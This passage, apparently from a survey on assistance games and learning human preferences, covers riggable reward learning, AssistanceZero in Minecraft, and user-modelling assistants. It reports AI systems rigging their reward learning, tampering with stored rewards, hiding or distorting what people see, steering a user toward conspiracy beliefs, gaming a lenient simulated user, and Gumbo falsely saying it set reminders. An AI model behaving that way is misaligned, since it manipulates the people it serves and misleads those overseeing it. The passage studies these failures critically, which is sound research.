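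- The process is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on the environment μ, so that P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h). The agent's actions affect how much it finds out, but not what there is to find.
- The process is unriggable if the agent expects to learn the same reward function, on average, whatever policy it follows. Otherwise it is riggable.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. In Armstrong and colleagues' example, a child asks only one parent which career to pursue and follows the answer. Banking brings a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. If the parents are certain to agree, the process is uninfluenceable, because the child just learns what both of them think. If all four combinations of answers are equally likely, the process is influenceable but unriggable, because the choice of parent can change the outcome but the child can't predict in which direction.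 If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can choose the career by choosing which parent to ask.

Armstrong and colleagues trained agents on a small grid with the same structure, where each step reduces the reward by 0.1. When the mother was certain to say "banker", the agent still walked over to hear it and earned 9.5, though it could have earned 9.9 by going straight to the money. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the agent avoided asking, so its belief stayed evenly split and it took the money. This was worth 4.9 given that belief, but −0.1 under the doctor's reward function.

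Unriggable processes can go wrong too. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent's goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the goals, so that it will want black to win if it plays white, and white to win if it plays black. Each goal still has a probability of 0.5, so the process is unriggable. But the agent has a reason to make the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

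In our kitchen example, the learner that ignored its own influence is riggable. It starts with a probability of 0.5 that the person prefers tea. On average, that probability rises to 0.776 after the assistant serves tea and falls to 0.224 after it serves coffee. If tea is easier to make well, an assistant trained to score highly on this learner's estimates has an incentive to serve tea. With the corrected likelihood, the average stays at 0.5 whichever drink the assistant serves.

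*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a more extreme version of the problem. In reinforcement learning theory, the source of reward is outside the agent's environment, but a real system's rewards are stored on a computer inside that environment. A capable agent might therefore raise its reward by changing the stored rewards instead of doing the task.

### Hiding things from a person in order to help

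In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) study games in which the person and the assistant each see only part of the state. An action interferes with the person's observations if another action would have had the same effects and reward but given the person strictly more information. Even an assistant that shares the person's goals can have three reasons to interfere.

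The assistant may hide evidence because it knows something that it has no other way to communicate. In one example, a person asks a computer to list the available versions of a program, and only the assistant knows which ones are compatible with the other software. Its best action is to hide the incompatible ones. It has no such reason to hide anything if it has no private information, or if it can tell the person everything without giving anything up. A person who knows the assistant's rule also loses nothing, because the shortened list shows them which versions will work. Emmons and colleagues prove that if we judge the assistant's whole policy by its effect on a person who knows the rule, there is always an optimal policy that doesn't interfere.

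The assistant may also distort the evidence to learn something that the person's ordinary choices don't reveal. Suppose someone is choosing between two computers, both built around ordinary processors. The assistant makes one look as if it were built around graphics processors, sees which one the person picks, and uses that choice to schedule later jobs. This is a probe like setting out the teapot, except that it works by showing the person something false. The probe is unnecessary if the person and the assistant can communicate freely.

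The remaining reason is that people make mistakes. Suppose a person has to choose between two settings for a command. The worse setting is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The assistant can show a short summary that identifies the better setting but doesn't give its exact value. The person then compares an average of 4 with 0 and, with β at 1, earns 3.93 on average. If the assistant instead shows the full manual, which also gives the exact values, the person often picks the wrong setting when the better one is worth only 1. Their average falls to 3.86, so the assistant does better to show the summary.

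Emmons and colleagues also simulated a person choosing among five products, where the person sees one attribute of each product and the assistant may see another. When the assistant had no private information, hiding products only did harm. The more it knew, the more it gained from hiding some, though hiding too many kept the person from using what they knew. When the person chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five products, which meant making the choice itself.

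Hiding an option also affects later learning. The assistant knows what it hid and can allow for it, but a system later trained on a record of the person's choices can't, unless the record includes what the person could see. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) includes this dependence on what the person knows in its model, where the person's correction depends on both their preferences and what they currently believe about the assistant's private information.

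As in the off-switch game, an observer may be unable to tell whether interference is well-meant or harmful. Emmons and colleagues suggest that assistants could disclose when they interfere and let people override the interference.

### When the person comes to want something else

In all these cases the person's preferences stayed the same. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* lets the assistant's action a change them, by replacing the usual transition probabilities with

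T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

In its main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob objects at first, so the first showing has a reward of −100. But that showing turns him into a believer, and each later one has a reward of 100. A system that maximises Bob's satisfaction over time, as he judges it at each moment, will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

Better inference doesn't solve this problem. The system could know exactly what Bob wants at every moment, and its designer would still have to decide which of his preferences should count. The mathematics can't settle that either, because the same numbers could describe a child who hates vegetables and learns to love them. The paper compares eight possible objectives:

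| Objective | Preferences that count | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at each moment | Rewards making the person easier to please |
| Final reward | Those the person ends up with | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | Those the person starts with | Can lock them in, or leave the later person miserable |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the assistant | Gives up on helping them improve, and can still influence them |
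| Constrained real-time reward | Current ones, if the assistant leaves their development unchanged | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | Current ones, one step ahead | Makes the assistant less capable, and can still reward influence |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Requires a value judgement, and can still lead the person away from that set |
| Unambiguous desirability | All that the person could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

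Under the last objective, a policy qualifies only if every possible version of the person would like it at least as much as having the assistant do nothing. In Bob's case, the only policy that qualifies is doing nothing.

Planning less far ahead is not a reliable fix. It rules out influence that takes many steps and makes slow influence less rewarding, but it also hides delayed harm. For example, clickbait seems like the best choice only when a recommender plans one step ahead, because users lose trust in it later. The paper assumes that the designer knows all the possible preferences and how they change, so these problems don't come from poor data.

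*Constructive Alignment* (2026) also treats preferences as partly created by interaction. It proposes constraints such as limits on the assistant's influence and a requirement that people endorse, on reflection, the changes to their preferences. The requirements would be stricter for systems with more influence, so an assistant that makes one drink would need much less scrutiny than one that advises the same person for years. The paper does not present this as a complete solution, and somebody still has to decide how much influence is too much.

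### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is to model the assistant's influence, as the corrected likelihood does, but this slows learning. With the numbers above, about thirteen accepted cups provide as much evidence as two reaches for the tea tin on mornings when the assistant served nothing. An assistant that waits for strong evidence will therefore take longer to start helping.

The assistant's model of how it influences the person can also be wrong. A coffee drinker who gains 3 from accepting a served cup will drink the tea 73% of the time. So will a tea drinker who loses 1 by accepting it because they dislike fuss. If the assistant serves tea every morning, it can't tell these two people apart. *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (2026) reduces the risk by keeping several models of how the person reasons about the robot and choosing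 assistance without committing to one of them. But if several models fit equally well, the assistant needs different evidence to distinguish them.

*Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues, 2023) uses recordings of people at work to estimate how a person's goals, preferences or understanding of a robot change with experience. The robot then takes those changes into account when it plans. In a user study, a robot arm used this method to teach people to steer it better. Most people would welcome that help, but a robot that can predict how its actions change someone's preferences can also choose actions in order to change them.

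Another remedy is for the assistant to watch without acting on some mornings. At a belief of 0.881, setting out the teapot early has an expected reward of 0.643, so watching on one morning in ten lowers the expected reward by about 0.064 per morning. In return, the assistant can recover from its mistakes. Suppose politeness has raised its belief in tea to 0.99 when the person wants coffee. If it then updates only on the mornings when it watches, it needs about three of them on average to bring the belief back to 0.5, which takes about a month at one morning in ten.

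The assistant should choose at random which mornings to hold back and watch, rather than doing so only when it is unsure. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) finds that the best level of assistance falls as uncertainty about the goal rises, which is sensible if the assistant's uncertainty is accurate. But the polite coffee drinker's assistant was sure and wrong, so following that rule, it would never have held back.

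The assistant could also choose at random which drink to serve. This would help anyone who later studies its records, because otherwise people who like tea would be more likely to have received it. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) examines a similar problem in training data for reward models, where what users want is related to the prompts they write. In its case study, randomizing the type of prompt removes the confounding. In the kitchen, a coffee drinker would accept nearly every coffee and refuse about a quarter of the teas, which would show both that they prefer coffee and that they often accept tea out of politeness. But half the cups would be the wrong drink, so watching is usually kinder. Neither method would reveal that the assistant had changed the person's taste, because someone who has come to like tea will also choose it when nobody is helping.

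To prevent this, Armstrong and colleagues propose fixing the learning rule in advance, so that it refers to something the agent can't affect. For example, the agent could pursue the goal that people would have written down if they had never switched it on. In their grid, the rule is that the mother's answer is correct. When all four combinations of answers were equally likely, an agent with this rule made the longer trip to ask her and earned 5.0 on average. An agent without it asked the father, who was closer. It expected to earn 5.2, but earned only 2.45 when judged by the mother's answer.

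People can't easily improve a fixed rule later. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while the agent is running. The designers must therefore settle everything beforehand, including what counts as asking and who counts as a parent. A fixed rule can also exclude help that people want only because they have an assistant. If the rule is to make whatever the person would have made alone, the assistant will never make a cappuccino for someone who would love one but can't be bothered to froth the milk.

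## Building an assistant and testing it with people

Most of the assistants described so far chose among a handful of goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built one for a far larger problem and then let real people use it. It helps a player build a house in a simplified version of the computer game Minecraft. The player can see a plan of the house but the assistant can't, and they can't send each other messages. The assistant must work out the plan from the blocks the player places and breaks.

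The building area has 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each holding one of ten kinds of block, including air, so there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. The plans used come from houses that people built for an earlier study, and Laidlaw and colleagues held some out for testing. Some help, such as digging out a foundation the player has outlined, requires little knowledge of the plan, while other help, such as adding the final decorations, requires a lot.

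### Why the standard algorithm built nothing

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method that makes an action more likely when high rewards follow it. The resulting assistant built 0% of the house. A simulated player needed 203 actions with the assistant and 200 alone.

The scoring helps to explain this. A correct block earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, so a block that is right with probability p has an expected reward of

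p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

Building is worthwhile only if p is above 0.5. An untrained assistant choosing among ten kinds of block and 1,100 positions is nearly always wrong, so it soon learns that doing nothing is better and gets little practice at building well. The reward is also noisy, because it includes points from the player's own blocks and even a sensible guess about a hidden plan is sometimes wrong.

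Laidlaw and colleagues raised the assistant's share of the house to 7.2% by removing the network's memory, rewarding the assistant only for blocks it placed itself, and adding a training term for correct placement. But they warn that this reward could be dangerous, because the assistant might stop the player from building so that it could place the blocks instead.

### Predicting the plan and the player

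Their solution, AssistanceZero, extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. A chess program knows the rules and what counts as winning. The building assistant doesn't know what the player will do next or which blocks are correct, so its network has to predict both. It has four outputs:

- how promising each of the assistant's own actions is
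- how much reward to expect from here on
- how likely each kind of block is at each position in the plan
- how likely each of the player's possible next actions is

The predictions about the plan serve as the belief b(θ). They consist of only 11,000 numbers, ten for each position, although there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. These numbers are enough to calculate the expected reward of the next block because each block scores separately. They can't represent the fact that a wall is either all brick or all wood. But the network makes new predictions after every action, so when the player places one brick, the probabilities for the whole wall can change.

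To choose an action, AssistanceZero runs many short simulations:

1. Pick an action for the assistant, favouring those that look good or that the search has rarely tried.
2. Draw a response from the predictions about the player.
3. Work out the new state and estimate the reward from the predictions about the plan.
4. Continue until the simulation reaches a new situation, estimate the reward from there on, and use the total to update the value of every action along the way.

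The reward estimate in step 3 treats the two players differently. If h is the history before both act and h′ the history afterwards, it is

R̂ = Σ p(θ | h′) R_H(θ) + Σ p(θ | h) R_R(θ)

where R_H is the reward from the player's action and R_R the reward from the assistant's. The player knows the plan, so a block they place is evidence that it belongs there, and the estimate uses the updated belief. The assistant's own block is no such evidence.

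The network is trained to favor the same actions as the search, and to predict the rewards, the player's actual next action and the actual house plan. The plan can be a training target only because the researchers know it for every training house. There is no similar record of what people wanted in real kitchens.

With a simulated player that imitates people, the average results on new houses were:

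| | House completed | Player's actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player alone | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Standard PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

AssistanceZero uses separate training signals for prediction and action, but it still combines learning and control when it plans. Each simulated future includes the player's likely responses and the new predictions the network would make after seeing them, so the search can favour an action partly because of what the player's reaction would reveal. Joint learning and control therefore doesn't require an assistant to learn to predict and to act from the same targets, as long as it uses the predictions throughout the task. Laidlaw and colleagues did not test a planner that treated its current prediction as final, so we can't tell how much of the gain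 came from planning around later evidence.

### Which simulated player makes the best teacher

An assistant needs far more practice than real people could give it, so it trains with a simulated player, and the choice of that player matters. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight simulated players. Two learned to build by maximising reward, one of them in a way that approximates the Boltzmann formula. Three imitated recordings of people, and three combined imitation with planning. The recordings covered only 18 building sessions by five people, and in half of the sessions an experienced player acted as the assistant.

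The table shows the two reward-based models and the best version of each other kind. The prediction error measures how much people's real actions surprised the model:

| Simulated player | Prediction error | House completed after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only, PPO | 12.23 | 99% |
| Reward only, AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
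| Real people | – | 80% |

The reward-based players built much faster than people and were bad at predicting them. The imitators predicted people best, but their small errors added up until they fell far behind. Adding planning made their predictions slightly worse but brought their speed close to people's.

Laidlaw and colleagues then trained an assistant with each of the eight simulated players and tested each assistant with all eight. The assistants trained with reward-based players did worst, and those trained with players that combined imitation and planning did best overall. So the Boltzmann formula, a convenient model of a person reaching for a tin, was a poor model of somebody building a house. Memory also improved the imitation models' predictions, which suggests that what people did next depended on more than the current state and the plan. A model with memory can, for example,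 infer how skilled a player is.

### What happened with real people

Sixteen people took part in the final study. Each built the same house five times, first for practice and then in four conditions: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human helper. The order of the conditions varied because people get faster with practice. Participants did not know which assistant they had.

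With AssistanceZero, people placed and broke significantly fewer blocks than when they built alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. Participants were impressed by how it learned from corrections. In one case, it built the walls too high, and after the player broke a single block, it removed the rest of the extra height.

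The figures of 158 and 200 actions come from the simulated player, not from this study. Every participant followed a plan on the screen, so nobody changed their mind partway through, for example by deciding they wanted a bigger window.

The comparison with current training methods is also incomplete. Laidlaw and colleagues trained the imitation assistant in steps similar to a chatbot's early training, but did not go on to full RLHF. They explain that more than half of an assistant's actions are movements, and that nobody could say whether a step left is more helpful than a step up. But people could have compared longer clips, as they did when Paul Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots from human preferences in 2017. The study therefore shows that AssistanceZero beats imitation of a small number of recordings, but not that assistance games beat RLHF.

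### Learning from screens, documents and homes

Outside a game, an assistant has no list of block types and often no clear moment when the task ends. Newman (2024), in *Assistive value alignment using in-situ naturalistic human behaviors*, argues that household robots should learn from what people naturally do during a chore. The usual method, asking people in advance what they would prefer in an imagined situation, takes effort. Their answers may not match what they want when they are actually loading the dishwasher, and don't capture preferences that change as they work with the robot.

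It is easier to record what a person does on a computer than what they do in a kitchen. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that turns screenshots and other records into plain statements about a person, each with a confidence score, and revises them as new evidence arrives. An assistant called Gumbo uses these statements to offer help. Five people ran it for five days, and on the first day it only observed them. It inferred that one participant enjoyed planning trips, so it suggested changes to their honeymoon schedule instead of writing a new one.

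Participants judged 79% of the statements correct. The confidence scores were less accurate than giving every statement a confidence of 0.79, although Shaikh and colleagues call them well calibrated. They use the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and truth, where 0 is perfect. Gumbo scored 0.28, while the constant confidence would have scored 0.79 × 0.21 = 0.17. Most of Gumbo's error came from too little confidence, which is safer than too much but still makes the scores less useful for deciding when to act.

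People rated a quarter of Gumbo's suggestions 6 or 7 out of 7. Another 21% were promising, but Gumbo failed when it tried to carry them out. It told one participant that it had scheduled reminders, though it had no access to notifications. It also offered help with things people were already finishing or had finished.

*Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) describes Coco, a system that tries to learn when to offer help. If the person accepts an offer, Coco treats the timing as right, and if they dismiss it, as wrong. If Coco learned only from its own offers, it would learn to stay silent, much as PPO learned not to build. So it also looks back for moments when the person got stuck, repeated the same operation or asked an AI for help, and treats these as missed chances to help.

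Ten people used Coco for a week. Its score rose from 0.199 to 0.515 on a measure called F1:

F1 = 2 × good offers / (2 × good offers + unwanted offers + missed chances)

A missed chance counted only if the person asked for help while Coco was silent. Suppose Coco makes five good offers and five unwanted ones, and the person asks for help five times. The score is 10/20 = 0.5. If the person gives up asking, the score rises to 10/15 = 0.67, although Coco is no more helpful. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that they may have undercounted missed chances. No group used a version that didn't adapt, so some of the improvement may also have come from people getting used to Coco.

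In a separate test, a language model simulated four kinds of user. With the model used in the week-long study, learning raised Coco's score from 0.04 to 0.52 for a user who wanted as much automation as possible, but the score stayed at 0.39 for one who wanted help only when stuck. Across all four, Coco interrupted at 25% of the moments when the user wanted no help, up from 5% before learning, so someone who likes to be left alone could reasonably prefer the version that had learned nothing.

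An assistant can learn more from an edit to its draft than from a dismissal because an edit, like a push on a robot arm, shows what the person wanted instead. But a single edit may not reflect a general preference. Somebody who cuts a paragraph to meet a word limit may not want shorter paragraphs everywhere. The video-editing assistant in *Designing with Cinematic Language* (2026) therefore waits until several observations of the user's actions agree before it infers a preference. When a new task comes up, it suggests the relevant preferences, and the user confirms or dismisses each one before it affects the work.

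### Consent and privacy

A system that monitors a person's screen captures much more than it needs. *Behavior Latticing* (2026) describes a system that infers people's motives from their screens. Its instructions tell a language model to transcribe everything word for word, and state that the user has explicitly agreed to this, including the transcription of any names and emails. But the user can't consent for the people who sent those emails.

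Shaikh and colleagues built statements from the emails of 18 people. Participants flagged 7 of the 180 statements as breaches of privacy, even though a filter had checked the emails first. One participant was surprised that the statements named friends. Another found that the system had wrongly inferred their interests from a phishing email. An attacker could therefore change what an assistant infers about somebody by sending them messages.

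Accurate statements can be unwelcome too. Gumbo correctly inferred that one participant was unhappy with their job and that another was struggling to fix bugs, but the second participant found its statements judgmental. One of the five participants said they would never have installed Gumbo without knowing and trusting the researcher. Two sometimes forgot it was running, so a person who consents on the first day may not remember on the fourth that something is recording them.

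Coco reduces the risk by watching and learning on the person's own computer. During the study, only counts of good offers, bad offers and requests left the machine. Shao and colleagues also recommend that people be able to inspect, correct and erase what the system has learned, and withdraw their consent. These measures don't help somebody whose employer owns the computer. Shao and colleagues warn that the same technology could be used for surveillance.

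### From building houses to conversation

Laidlaw and colleagues also suggest training chatbots with assistance games. The actions would be messages, and θ would be a written description of a task. One language model would play a person who knows the description, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. The assistant would have a reason to ask questions, since it couldn't see the description. It would also have less reason to deceive, because deceiving the simulated person wouldn't convince the judge that the task was complete.

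In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested something very close to this. They trained copies of a small language model with different simulated users, each with an aim that was hidden from the assistant but visible to the judges. The most common kind of simulated user is an ordinary language model instructed to act like a user. Training with this role-player raised the assistant's score with the same role-player from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. Then 283 people wrote blog posts, stories or personal statements with two assistants side by side. They preferred the trained assistant to the original 51% of the time, which is no better than chance.

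Training worked better with a simulated user that had learned from real people's messages to chatbots. People preferred the resulting assistant to the original 58% of the time. Laidlaw and colleagues had mentioned such data as a possible extra, but here the assistant improved only when the simulated user had learned from it. A larger model made a better simulated user only if it had learned from real messages. Suh and colleagues did not measure deception, so that part of the proposal remains untested.

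Simulated users are too cooperative. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) reports an assistant that learned to keep asking whether the user had anything to add. The simulated user revealed the next part of its hidden goal each time, so the assistant earned high rewards without learning to ask specific questions. The researchers switched to a stricter simulated user for training. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) found the same weakness, as existing assistants did worse when the simulated users behaved more like real ones.

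Other papers change different parts of the game. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) trains an assistant to decide when to ask, using a simulated user who knows the intended meaning of an ambiguous question. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) lets goals change during the conversation and keeps a ranked list of them in plain language.

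*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a program that works without training. A language model proposes several things the user might want and weighs them against the conversation. REVOIR then estimates the value of asking a question and of acting immediately, and chooses the option with the higher value. Unlike most earlier methods, it takes into account that the user can correct a wrong action afterwards.

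Letting the person correct a mistake can reverse the decision to ask first. In our kitchen, the right drink was worth 10, and asking first was worth 7. Suppose the assistant instead serves a drink that it gives a 0.5 probability of being right, and the person can swap a wong drink for the right one, which reduces the value by 3. Serving at once is then worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (10 − 3) = 8.5. Asking first is better only if a swap reduces the value by more than 6. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let simulated users correct wrong answers, REVOIR asked fewer questions and needed less clarification in total, while the other methods needed more.

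They also tested REVOIR on household cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk. It satisfied 56% of the preferences of new simulated users, about 6 percentage points more than an assistant that always asked. But REVOIR asked all its questions before it started, and the users left the physical work to the assistant. The test therefore does not show whether REVOIR can learn from what a person does in the kitchen.

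### Would a large learned model keep the same uncertainty?

Rohin Shah doubts that assistance games will transfer to advanced AI built by scaling up deep learning. This training searches through possible programs for one that scores well. The intelligence is in the program it finds, so that program would itself have to be unsure what people want and learn from their behaviour. But training only checks what the program does on the training examples. Many programs would behave the same way on those examples, and only some would reason like the assistant in an assistance game. Shah would be more interested in the approach if advanced AI seemed likely to come from explicit planning or search.

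AssistanceZero explicitly predicts the plan and searches, which seems to partly answer Shah's concern. However, the finished assistant did just as well with the search switched off, building 27.3% of the house compared with 27.0% with it on. Without the search, its actions come straight from the network and may not depend on the prediction a developer can read. The assistant that kept asking whether the user had anything to add illustrates Shah's concern even more clearly. Its training rewarded it for learning what the user wanted, and it found a habit that worked only on that simulated user.

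REVOIR keeps its list of possible aims outside the network, where a developer can read it and see how it affects each decision. This avoids part of the problem, but a language model still writes the list and sets the weights. A contributor to *Is CIRL a promising agenda*, an online discussion that uses an older name for assistance games, points to two familiar difficulties: we lack a satisfactory model of how preferences lead to behaviour, and inference takes a lot of computation in large environments and long tasks. AssistanceZero has made progress on the computation problem, at least where each block is scored separately.

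I think Shah's objection is right about the limits of testing. Tests with people can show whether an assistant helps in the situations they cover, but not whether it will stay uncertain and open to correction in very different ones. The objection is not a reason to expect such assistants to be unhelpful.

### A test procedure

A developer who wants to know whether learning from actions is worthwhile should compare several conditions, using the same people and tasks the assistant has never seen:

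| Condition | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Person alone | Whether the help saves any effort |
| Assistant that only asks | What learning from actions adds |
| Assistant that only watches | What questions add |
| Assistant that does both | Whether the combination is worth building |
| Expert human helper | How much room for improvement is left |

The Minecraft study had the first, third and last of these. It couldn't include an assistant that asks, because the game has no messages.

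Participants should also bring their own goals where possible, because somebody copying a plan from a screen can't tell the researchers that the assistant has misunderstood what they care about. Suh and colleagues, for example, let participants choose a topic and answer a few questions about it, such as who the readers would be, before writing.

To compare an assistant that asks with one that watches, the developer needs a measure of effort that covers both actions and answers. Suppose a player needs 158 actions with the assistant that watches, and 140 actions and ten answers with the one that asks. Asking is better only if each answer takes less effort than 1.8 actions. Time also matters, since the robot arm that moved more legibly needed less input from people but took longer.

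Developers should count wrong help separately from correct help. In Minecraft, an assistant that places 40 correct blocks and 13 wrong ones gets the same score as one that places 27 correct blocks and no wrong ones, but the first leaves the player with 13 blocks to remove or live with. In a kitchen, the developer should record every drink the person throws away, every offer they dismiss and every change they undo, and ask afterwards about help they accepted but didn't want.

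Simulated people are still useful before this stage because they can play thousands of games, and a developer can test an assistant with simulated users it wasn't trained with. With one such user, Suh and colleagues' role-play-trained assistant scored 73.0 and the assistant that people preferred scored 82.8, so this test would have predicted people's preference. But a simulated user doesn't feel watched, forget that a recording is running or drink unwanted tea out of politeness unless somebody has programmed it to.

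The test should also last long enough for people to change their habits. The Minecraft players used each assistant for one house, and the studies of Gumbo and Coco lasted a week or less. These tests were too short to show whether an assistant had changed what people want.
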